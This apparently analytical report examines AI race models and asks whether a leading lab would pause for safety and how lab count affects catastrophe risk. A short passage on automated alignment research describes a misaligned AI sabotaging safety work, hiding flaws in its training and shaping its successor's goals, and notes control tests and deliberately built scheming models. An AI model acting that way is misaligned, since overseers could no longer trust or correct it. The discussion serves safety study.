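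Gan's values give less support to saving the lead for later. If the lab takes its 12-month pause halfway up the capability scale, the same kind of calculation shows the risk falling only to about 67%. A quarter of the hazard has already passed by then, and the lab spends the year with a much more dangerous model, which by itself carries a hazard of about 5% a month at first. Safety research would have to be about four times as productive during the late pause to do as well as the early one. Gan keeps that productivity constant throughout the takeoff period, whereas the people who want to wait base their case on the expectation that AI will increase it enormously.

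### How productive would the extra months be?

*Automated alignment research* means using AI to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Carlsmith considers it a main source of hope because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. A hundred thousand copies of a good AI researcher, working day and night, might do several years of human work in a month.

If they did, a short lead would be worth much more. Gan reruns his model with safety research twice as productive throughout the takeoff period. The risk at full speed drops from 75% to 32%, which is lower than the risk after a 12-month pause at the original productivity. Adding a 12-month pause lowers it to 6%. If safety research is only three quarters as productive as he first assumed, the risk is 86% at full speed and 60% after the pause. To decide whether a one-year lead is enough, a lab would need to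 know how productive safety research will be.

In METR's 2026 study of Anthropic, staff felt far more productive than the pace of progress in the company's models justified, which is a reason not to treat researchers' own impressions as the answer. METR could check those impressions because researchers can measure capability with tests that have right answers. Alignment is harder to measure. A training method that makes code run faster has plainly worked, but one that makes a model appear honest may have made it honest or may have taught it to hide its dishonesty.

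The 2026 *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* identifies open-ended conceptual research, where even experts struggle to check an answer, as the skill most likely to delay a handover to AI. If AI is comparatively bad at it, AI may already be speeding up capability research many times over by the time it is good enough for safety research. People could also become a bottleneck, because they have to understand the AI's work well enough to know that it is right, and a smarter AI doesn't make them read faster. Past a certain point, a stronger model might not give the lab any more usable safety research, because the lab would have to keep stopping for its staff to catch up.

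A misaligned AI might also do the work badly on purpose. If researchers asked it to find flaws in its own training, it could hide them. It could also arrange for the next model to share its goals. The roadmap gives these two threats the highest priority before the handover, ahead of the AI escaping.

As a remedy, it proposes several kinds of experiments. Researchers would test whether their monitoring could stop an AI that was trying to cause harm. They would deliberately create models that scheme, or do something similar, and see which treatments work on them. They would also test whether the AI can solve safety problems whose solutions people have found but not published. A lab can build many of these tests before its lead matters. Otherwise, it will spend the first months of the pause building them.

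The hopeful case has a plausible mechanism, but the 2026 evidence does not establish how many months of human safety research an AI could do in one month. AI might greatly speed up experiments but barely speed up judging whether a finished model is safe, in which case the lab would still need a good deal of calendar time.

### When delay does not help

A pause reduces risk only if people learn something during it. In Gan's equation, if safety knowledge stops growing, a 12-month pause raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 76%, because the existing model remains in use for another year. Safety knowledge could stop growing if the lab laid off its safety staff or used its best chips to serve customers. It could also stop if research on present models taught people nothing about stronger ones, or if the problem were as hard as in the most pessimistic scenario Anthropic set out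 in 2023.

The lab's existing model may already be dangerous. Suppose a lab catches its best model trying to influence the training of its successor. Stopping work on the successor helps, but the existing model is still running inside the company, perhaps with access to the company's code. The lab needs to withdraw it and go back to an older one. If the lab keeps a dangerous model running for a year because it earns money or is doing the safety research, the pause can lose much of its benefit.

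Computing power would also keep building up during a pause. Gan's table assumes that it stops growing, but in the rest of his main paper and in his companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), it grows whatever the lab does. At his rate of growth, a lab that paused for 12 months would restart with four times as much computing power. He assumes that this doubles the speed of research, so the takeoff period would last about 11 months instead of 18. A year's pause would then postpone the end of takeoff by only about five months, and by the same model the risk would be slightly over 50% instead of 40%.

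Chips can pile up during a pause, and the AI Futures Project points out that companies could also stockpile training data, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A lab could limit the resulting jump in capabilities by returning to full speed gradually, but this would also use up its lead.

Finally, a rival may overtake the careful lab, whose research then helps only if the rival adopts it. An inexpensive method might spread quickly, but a developer in a hurry is likely to ignore one that makes its models much slower or more expensive. The roadmap nevertheless discusses deliberately letting a rival overtake, so that the careful lab can put all its resources into safety research and give the results away, but predicts that chief executives would refuse.

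How soon a rival catches up can depend on what the leader does. The AI Futures Project puts China four to eight months behind the United States, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Chinese companies progress partly by using American discoveries and by *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, so a halt would leave them with less to copy. An American lab that paused alone would not gain those extra months, because Chinese companies could keep copying its American competitors.

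## Would a leading lab choose to slow down?

A lab that is far enough ahead to pause may still decide against it. Its managers must weigh the danger a pause would remove against the profit and influence they would lose if a rival caught up. Researchers have studied this choice with mathematical models since at least 2013, and in 2026 two of them published an experiment in which people played a simplified AI race for money. In the models, a lead gives a lab some room to be careful, but how much depends largely on what the rival does when the leader slows down.

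### How much safety can a lead buy?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is equally bad for all the teams.

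Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by a margin Δ and chooses safety level *s*. If the runner-up stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also what it can expect from winning. So it overtakes only if:

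*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*)

This simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

Suppose Δ is 0.2. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would overtake it, because the runner-up could expect a payoff of almost 0.4 from overtaking and only 0.3 from staying behind. With an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. To take full precautions, the leader would need a Δ of 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

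If full precautions would delay a team by ten months, a margin of 0.2 is a two-month lead. Against a completely hostile rival, with an enmity of 1, the leader does two months of safety work and uses up its whole lead. Against a rival with an enmity of 0.5, it can do four months of safety work and still finish just ahead, because the rival does two months of its own and would rather lose than do less. Labs' leads since 2024 have ranged from a few weeks to four months. With the same ten-month delay, those leads would leave time for at most 40% of full precautions against a completely hostile rival.

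The runner-up's enmity is what limits the leader in this calculation, so a leader can gain room for safety work by making its victory less unwelcome to others. If the runner-up kept a promise like the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, to stop competing with a careful project and help it, its enmity would in effect be zero, and the leader could take full precautions even with hardly any lead. A runner-up that thinks the leader is reckless or power-hungry has high enmity, even if its own motives are good.

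*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous future profits. Suppose the winner must give away half, and the companies regard money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster. A rival's victory is then less bad for them, which lowers an enmity of 1 to an effective 0.625. With a margin of 0.2, the leader can raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.32.

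The leader also gains from this promise. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.256, because the prize is smaller but the leader is more likely to avoid the disaster that would destroy it. The promise has to be credible, though, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such large profits might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

### Does it help to know where rivals stand?

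On average, Armstrong and colleagues found, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risk than teams that know nothing, including about their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | Capability matters a lot, enmity 1 | Capability matters little, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
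| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the left-hand column, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, so cutting safety can make up for only part of the possible difference between the teams. In the right-hand column, capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, and a team can easily overcome a disadvantage by cutting safety. Ignorance is safest in both columns. Full knowledge is less safe than partial knowledge in the left-hand column, but safer in the right-hand one.

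Suppose two teams have capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1. If they know nothing about either team's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they learn the margin between them, the leader drops to 0.2 when the margin is 0.2 and rises to 0.8 when it is 0.8. Small margins are more common than large ones, and the margin exceeds 0.5 only a quarter of the time, so knowing it lowers average safety to one third.

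Knowing the size of its lead would thus make a lab more careful if the lead were very long, but less careful if its rival were three weeks behind. Recent leads look more like the second case. But the teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they know to reward a careful rival or punish one that speeds up.

### When is a pause worth more than staying ahead?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. A firm's speed ranges from 0, a pause, to 1, as fast as it can go. A *safety threshold* rises steadily as safety research and institutions improve, but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk can grow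 as the firm gets further above it. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the trailing firm races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The best distance depends on the danger and the size of the lead. It can be zero, meaning the leader pauses at once, or the leader may do best never to pause.

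Suppose the leader is six months ahead of its rival and two months past the threshold, both measured in progress at full speed, and the threshold rises at half that speed. The leader pauses. After four months, safety has caught up and the rival is two months behind. The leader then moves at half speed, along with the threshold, while the rival continues at full speed. The rival catches up after another four months, and from then on both firms advance only as fast as safety does.

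The leader has given up its whole lead in exchange for a future in which neither firm is above the threshold. That trade is worthwhile only if the rival slows down once it has caught up.

Whether firms race or pace depends on the hazard of racing. Let *g* be the speed of the safety threshold, α the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers them. There are two cutoffs:

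| Hazard of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not all-out racing |

A racing firm advances faster than the threshold by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each one's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) than if both pace, so both prefer to race when the hazard is lower than that. A firm that slows down alone loses more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. The hazard therefore has to be higher before slowing down alone is worthwhile.

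In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *g* is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. By their formulas, two firms that start level at the threshold each get a payoff of 0.40 from pacing forever and 0.34 from racing forever, so both would be better off pacing. But if one firm has a small lead and its rival will race whatever happens, the leader gets 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up and then resuming racing, compared with 0.3448 by racing from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but a profit-maximising leader would race.

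So in the middle range, a leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do. It could understand the danger, prefer that everyone slow down, and still keep racing.

Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If the threshold rose at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, the firms would then stop racing at a much lower level of danger. In the model, a pausing lab cannot make the threshold rise faster by moving its chips to safety research, though that is the main step in most plans for using a lead. The model may therefore understate what a leader gains by pausing.

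If safety is very far behind, the leader never stops racing. If it paused, its existing models would stay dangerous for a long time and it would lose years of growth, so it prefers to take the risk and keep its lead. A lab that waits too long to slow down may therefore no longer want to, even though the danger has grown.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

In the middle range, two firms can hold each other back by threatening to race. Both advance only as fast as safety does, and if either speeds up, the other races from then on. The threat works if each firm quickly sees what the other is doing.

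Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where a firm's progress becomes visible only after a delay, when it releases the model. With a four-month delay and a safety threshold that rises at half of full speed, a firm can secretly race for four months and gain a two-month lead. Its rival then starts racing too, but too late to take that lead away. If the delay exceeds a certain maximum, cheating becomes worthwhile and restraint collapses. The delay matters only in the middle range, because below it the firms race even if they can see each other's progress immediately, and above it they have reason to pace however long the delay.

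Delays like this happen. The oldest unreleased model that METR found at Anthropic had been complete for more than three months. Fudenberg and Koh argue that labs could benefit from letting an embedded outside evaluator, such as METR, report on their internal progress.

Armstrong and colleagues' result seems to conflict with this, since their teams became more reckless when they knew more. The two results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. That assumption is closer to today's industry, where labs release models every few months and can change their plans between releases. But information about a rival helps only if the labs have some understanding, even an unspoken one, that each will hold back as long as the others do. Without that understanding, a lab that learns its rival is three weeks behind has a reason to hurry.

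### How strong is the pull of the prize?

Gan adds competition to his model of the takeoff period. Three labs start level, and each chooses what share of its computing power to put into capability research for the whole period. A lab that finishes sooner is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

Gan measures the pressure to race by a *hurdle*. This is how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard before a lab accepted the delay. If a single rule binds all three labs, the hurdle is 0.25% a month. For a lab in a race it is 8.3%, or 33 times as high. The higher figure has three parts:

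- 0.25 points come from impatience, since money is worth slightly less the later it arrives.
- 0.5 points arise because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its speed creates. The other two labs bear the rest.
- 7.5 points come from the prize. Each month saved improves a lab's chance of winning at its rivals' expense.

The prize has this effect even though finishing first does not guarantee winning it. In Gan's model, a lab that finishes a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three finish together.

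Gan derived these numbers from an assumption, not from the behaviour of real labs. The assumption is that racing labs put half of their computing power into capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's example, and Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The hurdle would have to be 8.3% for profit-seeking labs to race that fast despite a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the hurdle is 1.7%, and the prize accounts for a little over half of it.

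Because the labs start level, none of this tests what a lab with a large lead would do, but Gan's formula for the prize allows a rough guess. The prize gives a lab less incentive to hurry once it is fairly sure of winning, but a one-year head start over two level rivals would reduce that incentive by only about 16%. A two-year head start would roughly halve it. This calculation counts only the gain from finishing one month sooner and ignores how the rivals would respond. If it is roughly right, a lead of a few months would hardly change a lab's incentives, and even a very long one would leave it with a strong reason to hurry.

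Racing labs would also offset part of any improvement in safety by going faster. Gan supposes that safety research becomes 25% more productive, which by itself would reduce the risk from 75% to 63%. The labs respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

### What happens when one lab slows down alone?

In Gan's model, a rule that binds all three labs would cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power. The takeoff period would last 69 months instead of 18, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If only one lab cuts its research that far, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would achieve.

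Its rivals slow down less than those percentages suggest. At 35%, they finish the takeoff period after about 20 months, only two months later than before. If they had not slowed at all, the risk would have been about 61%. So most of the improvement comes from the restrained lab no longer adding its third of the hazard, and its influence on the others accounts for only about four percentage points.

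The restrained lab reaches the end of the takeoff period about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's formula its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. Smaller cuts by a single lab also lower the risk less than a third as much as a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to 10%, its rivals go to 46% and the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three labs had the same limit.

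Rivals may not slow down at all when one lab does. If the prize were smaller relative to the value each lab keeps whether or not it wins, a lab that cut back slightly would cause its rivals to speed up. Gan's standard values lie exactly on the boundary, where a small cut has no effect on rivals. His figure for the rivals' response is therefore weak evidence that real labs would slow down even a little.

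A pause might do more good if the lab that pauses is far ahead than if it is one of three evenly matched labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most capable firm, so a leader that pauses stops the frontier from advancing until its rival catches up. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the danger from the start, so if one of three labs pauses, the other two still add to it. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits a large lead better if AI models that trail by a year are much less dangerous than the leader's. Gan's is more realistic for leads of a month or two. Both analyses of one lab's restraint keep the number of labs fixed, but having fewer competitors could also change how hard each lab races.

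### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race game for money. Their main analysis covered 338 participants in 172 pairs, recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. Each participant played a company and chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round.

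The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. Players also earned a few pence in each round, and an Unsafe choice always earned more than a Safe one. But Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, this chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. In a 10% version, which the researchers added later, players chose it 64% of the time. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how the player raced, but it did not.

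When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players responded to their opponents. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 34%, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). When the researchers left out what the player had done in the first round, the increase was 27% and no longer significant (*p* = 0.113). In simpler analyses, which did not separate the effect by the players' previous moves, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this was not significant either.

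It is hard to tell how a lead affects people, partly because the leads were not assigned at random. Players get ahead in this game by choosing Unsafe, so those in front tend to be people who like choosing Unsafe. An experiment that gave one randomly chosen player a head start would be a better test, and it would not be hard to run.

Players who had fallen behind also had a reason to choose Unsafe that AI labs do not have, because under the rules only winners could suffer a setback. A player with little hope of winning therefore earned more from each Unsafe choice at almost no risk. A lab that causes a catastrophe would harm itself along with everyone else, whether it is leading or trying to catch up. The players also had only one opponent, little money at stake and no employees, customers or regulators.

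Even so, the experiment suggests that people in a race don't act purely on a calculation of risk. Players were about as likely to choose Unsafe when it could expose the winner to a 90% chance of losing everything as when the chance was 60%, and their choices were strongly linked to what their opponent had just done. If people who run AI labs behave similarly, a visibly careful leader may make its closest rival somewhat more careful, and a leader that cuts corners may encourage others to do the same. The experiment doesn't establish that the opponent's choice caused the response, because each choice also depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game.

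### Investors, staff and motives

In the models, each lab is a single decision-maker, but a real chief executive who wants to slow down has to persuade investors and staff. Investors who put in money for a chance at first place may refuse to fund a lab that gives it up, and a lab that loses its funding can't do much safety research. On the other hand, Gan leaves out labs' revenue from customers during the takeoff period. In his model, a lab that cuts its capability research has more computing power left for customers, so it could earn more in the short run. He may therefore overstate how much a lab would lose by pausing.

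Staff could push a leading lab to race or to slow down. Some engineers might leave a pausing lab for one where they can work on the most capable AI systems, while others want restraint. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing AI. A leader whose best researchers had signed it might lose staff if it raced. None of the models includes this possibility.

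In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. A lab whose managers also cared about everyone else would slow down at a lower level of danger. But those managers might also believe that only they can be trusted with powerful AI. They would then see losing first place as a danger to the world as well as to the company, and would be harder to persuade to pause than managers who only wanted money. Armstrong and colleagues leave out the extreme case, in which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

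Finally, a leader may not know that it is leading, because public scores are imprecise and leave out its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose a lab believes that its lead is between one and five months. If it is determined to stay in front, it can safely pause for only one month, even if its lead is really five. To pause for longer, it would have to find out how far behind its rivals are or accept that it might come second.

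## Does having fewer competing labs lower the risk?

In most formal models of an AI race, having fewer labs lowers the risk, and the largest drop comes when only one lab is left. Economists disagree about the effect of smaller reductions. In one model, going from five labs to two makes each remaining lab more reckless. The results differ mainly because of what each model assumes about an additional lab, such as whether it brings its own chips or takes them from the others, and how much danger it adds.

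### More teams mean smaller leads

A leader with many rivals is likely to have one close behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams speed up by cutting precautions, this alone makes more teams more dangerous. Suppose that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the teams know where everyone stands, and that each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Their formulas then give:

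| Teams | Leader's average margin | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.17 | 83% |

If full precautions take ten months, the average lead shrinks from 3.3 months with two teams to 1.7 months with five, and the leader can spend only that long on safety work.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 80% with five. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, so a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less reason to be careful.

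Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers. But when capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends only on its margin over the runner-up, so it matters which teams merge. If three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, merging the top two increases the margin from 0.1 to at least 0.5. If the bottom two merge and the new team is only as capable as the stronger of them, the margin stays at 0.1. If they reach 0.88 together, the margin falls to 0.02 and the race becomes more dangerous, even though it has one team fewer.

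Having fewer teams can raise the risk, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities differ widely. Only weak teams then cut their precautions much, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With capabilities between 0 and 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This effect requires capability differences several times larger than anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions, so it is a poor match for labs a few months apart.

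### Sharing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. If the industry's total resources are fixed, a larger share goes to speed when there are more firms, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

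In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level firms race even though success has negative expected value.

Firms may keep racing to build AGI even when they expect to lose from it, because dropping out alone would leave them worse off. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 60% whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80, so every firm would prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue can expect −120, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the prize. In this example, winning has a negative expected value once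 the chance of catastrophe passes one third. Each additional firm raises that chance, so at some point another entrant pushes it past that threshold.

*The Suicide Region* (2025), a separate model of the race, is similarly bleak about firms' incentives. It concludes that the race stops only if developers themselves bear the losses from ruin, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

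Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources lowers the risk of doom once AGI arrives if the number of firms is below the critical number, and raises it if the number is above. In both cases AGI arrives sooner. A plausible reason for the difference in risk is that a firm with a prize worth having uses some of its extra resources to protect that prize, while a firm that races only because others do uses them to beat the others.

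This is a formal argument for a single well-resourced project. A sole developer could choose not to build AGI if it expected to lose by building it, so it should be on the safer side of the cutoff, where extra chips and staff reduce the risk on arrival. But the extra chips and staff would also give governments and outside researchers less time to prepare, which the risk on arrival doesn't include.

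The order of policies also matters, because giving every lab in a crowded market more computing power before reducing the number of labs could increase the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, "so that they have room to pursue both safety and new capability". By contrast, a cap on computing power makes AGI safer on arrival in a crowded market but less safe in a concentrated one, though it delays arrival in both.

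Adding an unusually careful competitor can also lower the risk. According to UChicago Harris, the model supports a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private firms would respond by being more cautious. The risk therefore can't be judged from the number of labs alone. It is also unclear whether today's industry is above or below the critical number, since that depends on the value of AGI and the chance of catastrophe, neither of which anyone can measure.

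### From four labs to one

Using a model of the takeoff period, Gan estimates that the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four.

These figures rest on Gan's unusual assumption that, at any given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many labs there are. Each of two labs contributes half of it, and each of four labs a quarter. Gan assumes this to isolate how the number of labs affects incentives. With more labs, each one takes into account a smaller share of the hazard its speed creates and has more rivals from which it can take the prize.

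Gan also considers the case where each lab adds a fixed hazard equal to a third of the original total. The total hazard is then a third higher with four labs than with three, even at the same speed.

| Labs | Computing power each lab uses for capabilities | Risk if total hazard is fixed | Risk if each lab adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 6% | 4% |
| 2 | 11% | 53% | about 55% |
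| 3 | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% | about 83% |
| 5 | 95% | 81% | about 87% |

The second column applies to a fixed total hazard. The one-lab row follows from Gan's formulas. A lone lab wins the prize at any speed, so with a fixed total hazard it chooses the same slow pace as three labs under a common rule. The approximate figures in the last column are interpolations between values Gan reports, so they could be off by a point or so.

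With the total hazard held fixed, merging four labs into three lowers the risk by six percentage points, going from three to two lowers it by 22, and going from two to one lowers it by 47. Adding a fifth lab makes no difference, but only because the model reserves 5% of computing power for safety. Four labs already use the remaining 95% for capabilities, so a fifth can't increase that share.

When each lab adds its own hazard, individual labs race hardest if there are three of them. Under Gan's formula, the hurdle for accepting another month of delay is 7.5% with two labs, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each of five labs therefore behaves about as recklessly as each of two, but the total risk is much higher because more labs are adding hazard.

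Each lab in this model also has its own chips, so removing a lab removes its chips. In a real merger, the surviving company would keep both sets and could use them to move faster. The drop from 75% to 53% is therefore a better guide to what happens when a lab closes than when a rival buys it.

### When two competitors are the worst case

A year before his joint paper with two co-authors, Polborn (2025) found that additional competitors can make a race safer. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* starts from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany. Some of the project's scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Nobody knew for certain how powerful a bomb would have to be.

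In Polborn's model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone dies. If nobody does, the players compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a player's chance of winning.

The most reckless player alone determines the risk, so a player with tighter restrictions than another gains nothing from them. It will therefore loosen its restrictions until they match the most reckless player's, and everyone ends up equally reckless. A player that loosened its restrictions further would bring the whole group closer to the threshold. Its own death would be just as bad for it however many others died, but a small advantage improves its chance of winning less when it has more rivals, so it has less reason to loosen further.

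Let *N* be the number of players and *π* the value of the prize relative to survival. The pressure to take more risk is proportional to:

(*N* − 1) / (*N*² + *N* × *π*)

This is zero with one player. If the prize is worth less than survival, this is highest with two players and falls with each additional player.

The following figures are for Polborn's example in which the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, with a prize worth a tenth as much as survival. A player whose technology is 10% stronger than a single rival's wins 57% of the time in the middle column and 95% of the time in the right-hand column.

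| Players | Risk when strength matters moderately | Risk when strength is nearly decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34.4% |

Adding players helps much less when a small advantage is nearly decisive. Polborn's own formula gives a steeper fall, to 21% with ten players in the right-hand column, but it only rules out gains from small increases in recklessness. When a slight advantage decides the contest, a player can gain from a larger increase, and the figures above account for this.

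The calculated results also describe only the safest of the outcomes in which no player would gain by changing course alone. Everyone being as reckless as possible is another such outcome, however many players there are, because a player who held back alone would lose ground without making anybody safer. The calculation doesn't account for the possibility that ten players would find it harder than two to settle on the safer outcome.

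Polborn also finds that the player who values winning most determines how reckless everyone is. Suppose strength is nearly decisive and there are three labs, one of which values the prize twice as much as the other two. If the two more cautious labs merge, the risk rises from 40.5% to 41.7%. If the lab that values the prize most leaves instead, the risk falls to 27%. In this model, consolidation lowers the risk when it removes the most reckless developer, but raises it slightly when it merges careful ones.

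### When competitors build similar systems

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when firms release a system whose safety is uncertain. A firm can release it now or test it privately for one period and then decide whether to release it. A release shows whether the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. If both firms' systems are safe, a firm that released before its rival keeps more than half of the market.

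The risks of the two systems may be related, because AI developers use similar methods. Related risks can make firms rush. Suppose that each system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, that private testing would reveal any problem, and that the firm that releases first keeps 60% of the market. Going first gains a firm an extra 10% of the market, but only if both systems are safe. If the risks are independent, both systems are safe 64% of the time, and the expected gain is 6.4% of the market's profits. If the systems have exactly the same flaws, both are safe 80% of the time, and the expected gain is 8%.

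Suppose that releasing an untested system to the whole market would cost a firm 7% of those profits on average. If the firms' risks are independent, neither gains by being the first to break a joint wait, but if their risks are identical, both gain by rushing. Even with independent risks, the wait can break down if one firm expects the other to release early. Releasing early too would give that firm only half the market, so its expected loss would be 3.5%, low enough to make early release worthwhile. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".

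Similarity can also lead firms to delay release. If private tests are unreliable and the systems have the same flaws, each firm can wait for the other to release first and learn from what happens. Both may then wait even though they would earn more in total if they released at once, so two firms don't always release sooner than one that owns both systems.

A sole developer would avoid both problems, but it could still release too early because it doesn't bear all of the harm. Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe system as the firm does, and an unsafe one costs the firm ten times its profit and society a hundred times that profit. If private tests catch 80% of unsafe systems and the next period's profits count as much as this period's, the firm releases immediately when the chance of a problem is below 11%. Society would be better off if the firm did this only when the chance was below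 2.4%. The two limits would be equal if the firm's liability were five times as high.

This model covers only two firms and a harm that ends when they withdraw the system. It doesn't show whether five firms are safer than three, or whether anyone could still withdraw a system after a catastrophe.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Resources of an additional lab | What determines the danger | What a sole developer gains from speed |
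|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Its own | The winner's precautions | Nothing |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A share of a fixed pool | How firms divide resources between speed and safety | An earlier prize |
| Gan | Its own | The speed of every lab | A slightly earlier payoff |
| Polborn | Its own | The most reckless player | Nothing |
| Choi and colleagues | Its own | The safety of every released system | An extra period of profit |

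Gan and Polborn disagree less than their conclusions suggest. When each lab brings its own hazard, the part of Gan's formula describing the contest for the prize has the same form as Polborn's. Gan assumes the prize is worth three times what a lab keeps just by surviving, and at that value Polborn's formula also peaks at three competitors instead of two. Beyond three, each lab in both models becomes somewhat less reckless as more join. But Gan adds up the danger from all the labs, so a fourth and fifth lab still make the world less safe, whereas Polborn counts only the most dangerous lab.

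Which of them is more accurate depends on the danger. If a catastrophe requires a system above some threshold of capability, and that threshold is the same for every lab, a fifth lab at the same level adds little risk. If any lab might make its own mistake in training or let its model escape, each additional lab adds to the risk. Loss of control probably involves some of both, because labs use similar methods but have different staff, security and training runs.

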